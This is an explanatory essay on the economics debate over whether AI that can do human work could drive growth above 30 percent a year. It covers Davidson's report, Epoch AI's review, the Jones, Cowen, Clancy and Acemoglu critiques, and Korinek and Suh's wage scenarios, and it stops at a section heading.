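# The debate over AI and explosive economic growth since Tom Davidson's 2021 report

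## What did Davidson's report claim?

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and most economists who make long-range forecasts expect similar or slower growth for the rest of this century. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could make growth much faster. An economy can't produce more people the way it produces machines, and AI that did people's work would remove that limit. Tom Davidson (2021) made this case at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Much of the later debate responds to his report, including a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI.

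Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might transform society, because the answer affected how it split its money between causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted an estimate that gave about an 80 percent chance that AI would push world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing this startling estimate, and concluded that it did not. Most of his argument concerns what would happen if AI could replace human workers across nearly the whole economy. (AI that can perform all the tasks humans can is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) He separately estimated how likely such AI is and when it might arrive.

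### What 30 percent growth means

Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Explosive growth means GWP growth above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate.

An economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and becomes about 700 times as large in 25 years. No large country has come close to 30 percent growth. China averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries.

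*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson's (2021) companion post for general readers, uses the mobile phone as a concrete example. The first commercial model, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years.

### Some growth economics

Growth models describe how an economy turns inputs into output. The usual inputs are labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity, or TFP. If output doubles while labor and capital stay the same, TFP has doubled.

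Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can invest part of its output in machines, which then raise output further. But if only capital accumulates, each addition raises output by less, and growth slows. Davidson suggested that a billion excellent laptops would raise output if they went to the workers who would gain most from them. After ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference, because nobody would be free to use them.

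Many factories can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same solar panel design as the first. So an economy that doubles its labor and capital can double its output by copying every factory. If it doubles its technology as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Only the returns to the accumulable inputs matter for growth, as the economist Anton Korinek stressed in *Comments on GWP Growth* when he reviewed a draft of the report. In a simple illustration, K stands for all the accumulable inputs, output equals K^a, and people invest a fixed share s of output. Ignoring wear and tear, K grows at the rate sK^(a−1). If a is below 1, growth fades as K gets bigger, unless an outside factor, such as a rising population, sustains it. Growth is steady if a equals 1 and keeps accelerating if a is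 above 1.

The last concept is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese by the ton, but a person still has to put each sandwich together. Assembly is then a bottleneck, because the number of sandwiches depends on that person's speed, however good the machines get. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output in this way. When it is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for the scarce one, and output can keep rising.

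### The argument from history

Growth used to be far slower than it is now. In the data Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The second tenfold rise took much less time than the first.

Davidson explained the historical speed-up in growth with a feedback loop. Better farming methods produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people came up with more ideas. Suppose that every hundred new ideas let the population double. A small population might need 3,000 years to find the first hundred. After doubling, it might need only 1,000 years for the next hundred, and after doubling again, only 300. Growth accelerated because labor, capital and technology could all accumulate and had increasing returns, meaning that doubling all three more than doubled output.

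This loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating, and US income per person has risen at a steady rate of about 1.8 percent a year since 1870. Davidson thought this rate held steady because the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, which made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Because the UN expects population growth to slow, he leaned toward expecting slower economic growth without advanced AI.

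AI could restore the loop. If Google built robots that could do any task a human laborer can do, at lower cost, total labor would include both humans and robots, and an economy could increase it by investing output in more robots. Labor could then grow with output again. More ideas would raise output, more output would pay for more AI workers, and those workers would find more ideas.

In Davidson's model, growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Technology A improves at the rate A^φ times research effort. When φ is below 1, steady progress takes ever more effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at about −2 for the United States, which means the effort required rises steeply. If machines can do the work in both production and research, growth accelerates as long as β/(1−α) is greater than 1−φ, where α and β measure how strongly production and research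 respond to more machines. If α and β are both 0.9 and φ is −2, the condition holds, since 9 is greater than 3. If AI takes over only production or only research, whether growth accelerates depends on which plausible values one picks.

The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than the algebra. Data from before 1500 are so poor that they can't rule out roughly flat growth from 5000 BCE to 1600, and most papers on very long-run growth describe a one-time structural change around the industrial revolution. Davidson supported the loop by citing the economist Michael Kremer's work on five regions that were cut off from one another after the last ice age. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. This is suggestive, but five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

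### Standard growth models and ignorance

His next argument relies on models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, rather than on ancient data. In many of these models, growth speeds up dramatically if one assumption is changed so that capital can substitute for labor with an elasticity above 1. Additional laptops then remain useful even without more people to use them, because AI can use them too. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, where computers double in productivity every two years, fully automating labor raises growth from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

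Partial automation has a much smaller effect on growth. Davidson gave most weight to a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In that model, automating a fixed batch of tasks raises output once, and growth then falls back to its old rate. Growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading. He concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. He used a "virtual worker" as a rough stand-in for such AI, meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do working remotely.

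Davidson's remaining argument was that if nobody really understands why growth sped up in the past or why it has been steady since, 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. Someone in 1600 would have been wrong to dismiss 3 percent growth as absurd.

The arguments from history and from standard models are not independent, because both assume AI that can replace workers nearly everywhere. The argument from ignorance doesn't assume this, but it adds little to the final estimate, since Davidson gave explosive growth only about a 2 percent chance without such AI.

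### The probabilities

Davidson estimated an over 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to drive explosive growth this century, and an over one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying these gives an over 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century.

These figures are lower bounds, and his central estimate of the chance of explosive growth was about 30 percent. He put the chance that a virtual worker would be developed by 2080 at about 45 percent. If one were, he thought it 80 percent likely that the economics would point to explosive growth, and 25 percent likely that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it anyway. Together, these estimates imply about a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if a virtual worker were developed, and a little under 30 percent overall. He wrote that on another day he might have put the overall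 chance at 15 or 60 percent. He also saw about a 40 percent chance that growth in income per person would fall below 1.5 percent a year.

Economists were far more skeptical. In the survey that Davidson relied on, the average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and no expert put the chance of an average above 6 percent higher than 10 percent. Davidson took this as real evidence against his view, but noted that nobody had asked the experts about AI or extreme outcomes. The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks because it collected forecasts of average growth, and seventy years of 2 percent growth followed by ten years of 30 percent average only about 5 percent.

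### The objections he took seriously

Davidson rejected the objection that 30 percent annual growth is too far outside the historical range, because 3 percent growth was once too. He was also not troubled that some of the models predict infinite output, since a model can be useful even if it fails once the economy nears physical limits.

He found other objections partly convincing. One is that an essential task may remain unautomated, perhaps because people want a human to do it, as with caring for the sick. Another is that regulation, the supply of raw materials or the time that experiments take may limit how fast a human economy can grow.

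The objection with the most definite consequence was that the economy showed no sign of approaching explosive growth. If growth were about to reach 30 percent, some large sector should already have been growing at that pace, and none was. Tests that the economist William Nordhaus had run on US data also suggested that explosive growth was not near. Davidson inferred that it would probably not happen for about 20 years, until the early 2040s. This inference was tentative because he did not know how far in advance such signs would appear, and it barely changed his view of 2050 to 2100.

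### Benjamin Jones's criticism

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, called 30 percent growth "very unlikely" in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He had helped develop the task-based model that Davidson favored. His main criticism concerned bottlenecks.

Jones argued that whatever an economy gets very good at producing becomes cheap and stops mattering much to total output, while the things it is bad at take up a growing share of spending. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Productivity like that made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Computing got cheaper by more than 30 percent a year, yet overall productivity growth seemed, if anything, to slow. AI could run into the same problem even if it automated a job completely.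 Self-driving cars, for example, replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster.

Davidson replied that output could rise a long way before the bottlenecks limited it. Expert medical advice, teaching, legal help and business consulting are scarce, and AI could supply them without new roads or factories. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent, but Davidson got a fourfold rise in output. He used a standard formula for output, (½x^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where x is productivity in the automated half and ρ is −½, for an elasticity of substitution of 2/3. As x grows without limit, its term vanishes, which leaves (½)^(−2), or 4. The same formula gives Jones's 50 percent if the elasticity is about 0.37.

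Even the larger figure allows only a few years of explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, output rises fourfold in a little over five years, and by 50 percent in about a year and a half. Davidson's probability estimates counted only spells of more than ten years, and ten years at 30 percent multiplies output almost fourteenfold. To sustain growth for that long, AI would have to keep moving into the other half of the economy. Davidson thought it might, by designing robots for physical work or by inventing things people would pay a lot for, such as much longer lives. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has since applied the bottleneck idea to research itself, concluding that with bottlenecks of typical strength, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however good it is at them.

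Jones and Davidson moved closer during their exchange. Jones found 30 percent growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, and Davidson agreed that the case weakens the longer the growth has to last. Davidson added that the growth might last longer if the measure also included what AI systems and robots consume, a distinction Korinek had raised in his own review. GWP counts goods for people, so most of the energy and upkeep that AI systems use would not count as final output. Korinek compared the AI and human economies to two islands that trade with each other. Output nearly doubles every year on the AI island but rises only modestly on the human island, because AI services are a small part of what people buy and energy keeps getting more expensive. In this scenario, one of those he considered central, AI takes off without explosive growth in GWP.

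## Would AI that can do human work make growth explosive?

Most of Davidson's case rested on AI that could replace workers almost everywhere. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, assumed such AI and asked what would follow. Open Philanthropy supported their project and Davidson gave them feedback, so their review is not fully independent of his report. The review sets out three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections.

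They counted growth as explosive if GWP in any one year was more than 30 percent above its previous peak, whereas Davidson's probabilities covered only explosive growth lasting more than ten years.

### Increasing returns

One argument is a simpler version of Davidson's feedback loop. Output is Y = AK^β, where A is technology and K is everything physical that an economy can build, including AI systems that do people's work. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K, so if β is 1, doubling K doubles output.

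Technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (This φ is one minus Davidson's, so his −2 becomes 3.) Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1.

The ratio λ/φ is the long-run return on research. If research spending keeps doubling, each doubling multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu took a value of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' US data, so technology improves by about 25 percent per doubling. If the whole economy doubles, including research, the extra K multiplies output by 2^β and better technology multiplies it by about another 1.25. With β at 0.68, output also doubles and growth is steady. With a higher β, output more than doubles, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

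Copying every factory would imply a β of 1, so the threshold of 0.68 leaves some room for shortages of land or minerals. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this argument strong, partly because the theory fits the past fairly well. They conceded that institutions might explain growth better, in which case adding workers would achieve less. The inequality also doesn't determine when or how quickly growth would accelerate, and they acknowledged that growth could accelerate for a while and stall before it reached 30 percent.

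### The cost of a digital worker

Explosive growth might not even need new ideas. If AI counts as labor, an economy with fixed technology can build more labor as well as more capital, and its growth rate depends on how cheaply it can do so. With US data, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula comes to roughly

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job.

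They based c on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, for Open Philanthropy, that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computing operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that much computing cost about $15,000. A savings rate of 20 percent, ordinary for a Western country, then gives growth of 30 percent a year.

The result depends heavily on that cost. Carlsmith's high estimate of the brain's computation is ten times larger, which raises the cost to $150,000. At the same savings rate, growth is then only about 6 percent, and 30 percent growth would require saving all output. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a decade of falling prices would more than offset the tenfold increase. AI might also use computation more efficiently than the brain does.

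Other costs could matter as much. The calculation ignores wear and tear. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, the required savings rate would double to 40 percent. The calculation also leaves out robots. An industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, the formula would give growth of about 7 percent. Delays in investment could cut growth to about 60 percent of what the simple model predicts, so a predicted rate of 30 percent would fall to below 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu called this reduction minor, but it would take a borderline case well below their threshold. They did not strongly endorse the calculation's conclusions.

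Erdil and Besiroglu also addressed a problem close to Korinek's point about what GWP counts. Doubling the human population can double output because there are twice as many consumers, but AI workers add to GWP only if each person consumes more. They granted that this is harder, but answered that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

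### A one-time jump in output

The remaining argument allows for some tasks that AI can't take over. Automation then has a level effect, meaning it raises output once rather than making growth permanently faster. If the rise is large and quick enough, growth is still explosive during the rise.

Let f be the share of tasks that stay unautomated, and let ρ set how strongly tasks depend on one another. A ρ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, and a ρ of −2 to an elasticity of 1/3. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. If machines become almost infinitely productive at everything else, output rises by a factor of

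f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

This factor combines two effects. Automated tasks stop holding back production, which multiplies output by f^(1/ρ). The workers and equipment that used to do those tasks then move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by another 1/f. With f at 0.1 and ρ at −1, each effect raises output tenfold, and together they raise it a hundredfold. With f at 0.25 and ρ at −2, output rises eightfold, but only twofold if the freed workers and equipment can't move. Davidson's fourfold figure, from his exchange with Benjamin Jones, doesn't include the second effect.

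| Tasks left to people (f) | ρ | Rise if freed inputs can't move | Rise if they can | Years the larger rise takes at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 17.6 |
| 25% | −2 | 2-fold | 8-fold | 7.9 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 4-fold | 8-fold | 7.9 |

Whether growth is explosive depends on how long the rise takes as well as how large it is. A hundredfold rise is explosive throughout only if it takes less than about 18 years. Spread evenly over 40 years, it amounts to growth of 12 percent a year.

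Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument less robust than the other two. They had no good evidence on f. For ρ, they relied on studies of the US economy that suggest values between −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measure how easily capital replaces labor, which may differ from how easily AI's output replaces work that only people can do. The assumption of near-infinite productivity also inflates the results. If AI added only nine times the existing input to every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

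### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each objection was to block explosive growth. They used this scale: "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 percent), "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent), "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent), "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 percent), "likely" (66 to 90 percent), "very likely" (90 to 99 percent) and "virtually certain" (above 99 percent).

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
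|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI down | Unlikely |
| Inputs such as land and energy run short | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control to use widely | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
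| Physical laws limit growth | Very unlikely |

They imagined regulations that would cap the size of training runs, require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to withhold training data, but doubted such rules could last for decades. AI offers so much wealth and military power that countries would be tempted to abandon the rules. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power a given system needs, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They cited England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s.

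That precedent is about stopping a technology from spreading abroad, so it is a poor guide to rules on its use at home. A hospital can't easily hide an AI surgeon, and enforcing a medical licensing law doesn't require global surveillance.

Erdil and Besiroglu used history to estimate the risk that a scarce input would hold back growth. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population growth, has appeared in that time. They inferred a rough 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth rose tenfold, but lowered that figure after looking at particular inputs. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy that people use, and cities cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land, so output could grow about a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency. They said this would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or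 less, although a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 percent a year, slightly below their threshold for explosive growth.

Room to expand also doesn't guarantee fast growth, because someone has to build the power stations and factories. The main precedent Erdil and Besiroglu cited was China's catch-up growth, which ran at about 10 percent a year over long periods and peaked at about 15 percent. Explosive growth would require double that peak rate, and they thought AI could help reach it.

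One objection is that automation may be slow because some tasks, perhaps physical ones, may need vastly more computing power or data than others. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, it would grow by only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. They added that when tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated matter most.

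Suppose, in their formula, that ρ is −1 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output rises fourfold as the share of tasks left to people falls from 100 to 50 percent, which takes 50 years, an average growth rate of 2.8 percent a year. It rises fourfold again as the share falls from 10 to 5 percent, but in only five years, an average of 32 percent a year. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore not rule out a later explosion, but the explosion would depend on machines taking over nearly all of the last tasks.

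Each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed alone, but if they were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the objections are correlated, because AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They concluded that, given AI able to do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that estimates below 20 percent are "unreasonably low". The second claim is too strong, because someone who took the top of each of their ranges and saw little correlation would arrive at an estimate below 20 percent.

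Epoch AI later built these ideas into a simulation, *GATE* (2025), in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. In its default scenario, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found hard to believe. Epoch acknowledged that the model lets AI replace all human labor without robots and immediately moves 20 percent of world output into AI, and it does not treat the results as forecasts.

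### Tyler Cowen's case for slower growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about AI but expects it to raise growth only modestly. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025) treated intelligence as one input among many. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still have to approve them, which would limit how fast new drugs arrived. Cowen compared an economy to a basketball team whose worst defender lets the other side keep scoring. He argued that where people and AI work together, people will soon be the weakest players, and much of the extra intelligence will go to waste.

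Cowen also expects institutions to adopt AI slowly. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to 40 years, but that large parts of the economy have little reason to hurry. He told one AI enthusiast that sitting in on a university's faculty senate would show how slowly institutions change. By May 2026 he estimated that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits made up 40 to 50 percent of US output, and he called them "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

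He argues from history that growth has stayed close to 2 percent through enormous changes in technology. Even in the Industrial Revolution, British growth rose from about 0.6 percent a year between 1760 and 1780 to a peak of about 2.4 percent between 1831 and 1873. The development of Korea, China and India brought a huge number of educated people into the world economy, yet US growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently.

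Cowen's forecast has barely changed since 2023, when he guessed in *The economic impact of AI*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. He settled on half a point in 2025, and in May 2026 he still expected growth to rise from 2 to 2.5 percent. Over 50 years, that would lift income per person from $80,000 to almost $275,000 instead of $215,000. Some economists who share his optimism about the technology forecast faster growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, for example, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

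Slow sectors alone don't explain why Cowen's growth estimate is so low. If half the economy keeps growing at 2 percent and the total grows at 2.5, the other half must be growing at only 3 percent. His estimate therefore depends mostly on his claim that people will hold AI back even where firms adopt it eagerly. That claim is plausible while people remain part of the process, but Erdil and Besiroglu were asking about AI that could replace them.

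The historical record fits both views. The theory that Davidson and Epoch used is also consistent with steady growth as long as people do the research. Without the new talent from Asia, US growth might have fallen further as ideas got harder to find. Cowen doesn't claim to know why growth has been so smooth, and he thinks anyone else who can't explain it should be wary of predicting a sharp break.

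### Clancy and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

*The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, about what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. Both took explosive growth to mean growth of at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance, and Besiroglu gave it 65 percent.

Clancy compared invention to an assembly line on which every task has to get done. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, progress takes half as long. But if each year machines take over 1 percent of tasks and each remaining task gets 1 percent harder, the effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thought this roughly described the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators but growth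 stayed the same. For growth to accelerate, automation would have to speed up a great deal or reach every task.

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely need one or the other, and expected AI to deliver it. Past automation replaced small parts of production and needed engineers to redesign everything around each new machine. An AI system that could do whatever a person can do would fit into existing jobs, and more computing power could take over much of the engineers' work. He thought it would take only a few decades to go from enough computing power to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent. Even if AI could not do a quarter of tasks, he expected output to rise by a factor of ten to a hundred.

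Clancy answered with what he called "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. An AI system may have to learn some jobs at the speed of an apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Doctors, plumbers and accountants need licenses. Some intelligence will go into contests that produce nothing overall, such as rival advertising campaigns. He thought no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but that together they probably would.

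Besiroglu suggested that researchers with a thousand times more mental effort could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. For example, they could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later.

The main weakness in Clancy's case is that he never estimated how many bottlenecks would last, or for how long, and the jump in output stays small only if a large share of tasks remains unautomated. Several of his examples also give reason to doubt that AI could do all human tasks, which the debate had assumed. Besiroglu's case is weakest where it relies on AI to remove the obstacles to AI, because the experiments, simulations and pressure for looser regulation he counts on all require systems that are already very powerful and widely used. Running trials side by side also doesn't make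 a slow disease progress faster.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones takes a position close to the middle. He thinks growth may well accelerate if machines can do everything people do, but that "weak links" will slow the acceleration. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

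Further argument has not brought the camps together. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Clancy describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for understanding the other side. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median AI expert's estimate stayed at 25 percent, while the median estimate among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

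Clancy thinks this is because the arguments on both sides, including his own, are too weak to change people's views much. For example, a growth model that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti published in 2026 produces growth above 20 percent under some assumptions about AI and business-as-usual growth under others.

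## Why do ten-year estimates differ so widely?

Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise US GDP by roughly 1 percent over ten years. He contrasted this with increases of 100 and 300 percent, which he attributed to two scenarios by Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

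A rise of 1 percent over ten years is 0.1 percent a year, a doubling is about 7 percent, and a quadrupling is about 15 percent. Even the highest of these rates is half the threshold for explosive growth.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives yearly growth rates rather than ten-year totals. In the faster scenario, growth rises sharply after about three years and settles at 18 percent a year. Seven years at that rate would slightly more than triple output, so a quadrupling or more within ten years fits their model.

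The two papers answer different questions. Acemoglu tried to predict what AI would do to the economy in the next decade. Korinek and Suh assumed dates for the arrival of AGI and worked out what would follow.

### Adding up cost savings

Acemoglu's method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task gets cheaper, the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs. If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes and in an economy that uses its resources efficiently.

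For AI, Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI could affect, the part of it that would be profitable to automate, and the average cost saving:

20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", by Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of about 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (20 percent), the share of those worth automating (23 percent) and the average cost saving (14.4 percent). The 20 percent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which job tasks language models could speed up. The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how much of the work that computer vision could do would be worth automating. The cost saving is based on two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent,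 and Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer support agents 14 percent more productive. The average is 27 percent, but labor makes up only a little over half of costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on context and there may be no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. He lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent to account for this. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also encourages investment. In 2025 MIT Technology Review gave his forecast for GDP growth as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years (quoted in Greenspun 2025).

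His weakest input is the estimate that 23 percent of the work AI could do is worth automating. It is based on computer vision rather than language models, and the share should rise as AI gets cheaper.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four channels by which Acemoglu thought AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers two of them, AI taking over people's tasks and AI making people better at their tasks. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, as well as entirely new tasks, some of which he expected to be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. The most important omission is AI-driven scientific discovery, which Acemoglu set aside because he doubted that it would have large economic effects within ten years. His estimate therefore excludes Davidson's feedback loop between research and output.

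Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with larger inputs and got a 6.8 percent rise in TFP over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's result. The formula multiplies three uncertain numbers, so differences in the inputs compound. If AI can affect 60 percent of work, half of that work is worth automating and the saving is a little under 23 percent, the result is 6.8 percent.

Cowen objected to the method in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He pointed out that an earlier draft's figure of 0.71 percent was for the whole decade, and said that 0.71 percentage points a year, somewhat above his own usual forecast, would have been plausible. His objection to the method has force because a sum of savings on existing tasks can't include products that don't exist yet. A similar sum for the internet in 1990 would have included cheaper letters and catalogs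 but not search engines. Still, new products usually take time to matter, so leaving them out is a bigger problem for a 30-year forecast than for a ten-year one.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh divided all work into very small tasks and ranked them by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises steadily as computing improves. In the simulations, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks in short supply hold back output.

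Automating another task puts plentiful machines to use, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also pushes more people into that work, which lowers their pay. Wages rise at first and fall later, because the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling as automation spreads. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and tasks depend very heavily on one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. People are still essential for the remaining 9 percent, but those tasks don't need every worker, so some workers have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

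Investment pushes wages back up, because more machines make people scarce again. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some of it always remains for people, and wages can rise forever as long as investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and wages collapse if the automation rate exceeds 18 percent.

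If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually reach it. Wages then collapse no matter how much people save, because no task is left that only people can do.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | AGI arrives | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Grows about 2% a year | Grow about as fast as output |
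| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI arrives |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Growth reaches the same rate much earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never | Gets an early boost from rapid automation, which then slows | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates are assumptions taken from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In both AGI scenarios, the paper's starting values imply that wages end up almost two-thirds below their initial level.

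Much of the growth comes from investment. In the baseline scenario, machines automate half of people's remaining tasks within ten years. By Korinek and Suh's formula, that alone would raise output by only about 31 percent. To double output, as in the figure Acemoglu cited, the economy would also need about 80 percent more capital.

The 18 percent growth rate assumes even more investment, with people saving and investing 56 percent of output in the long run. They do so in the model because capital is so productive. Erdil and Besiroglu treated an investment rate of 20 percent as ordinary for a Western country. At that rate, long-run growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios would fade to zero, because nearly all investment would go into replacing worn-out machines. Their model holds technology fixed in these scenarios, so investment is the only source of growth once machines can do everything.

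A government could protect wages by holding automation back. If it started in year 14 of the baseline scenario, wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

### Scarce materials and automated research

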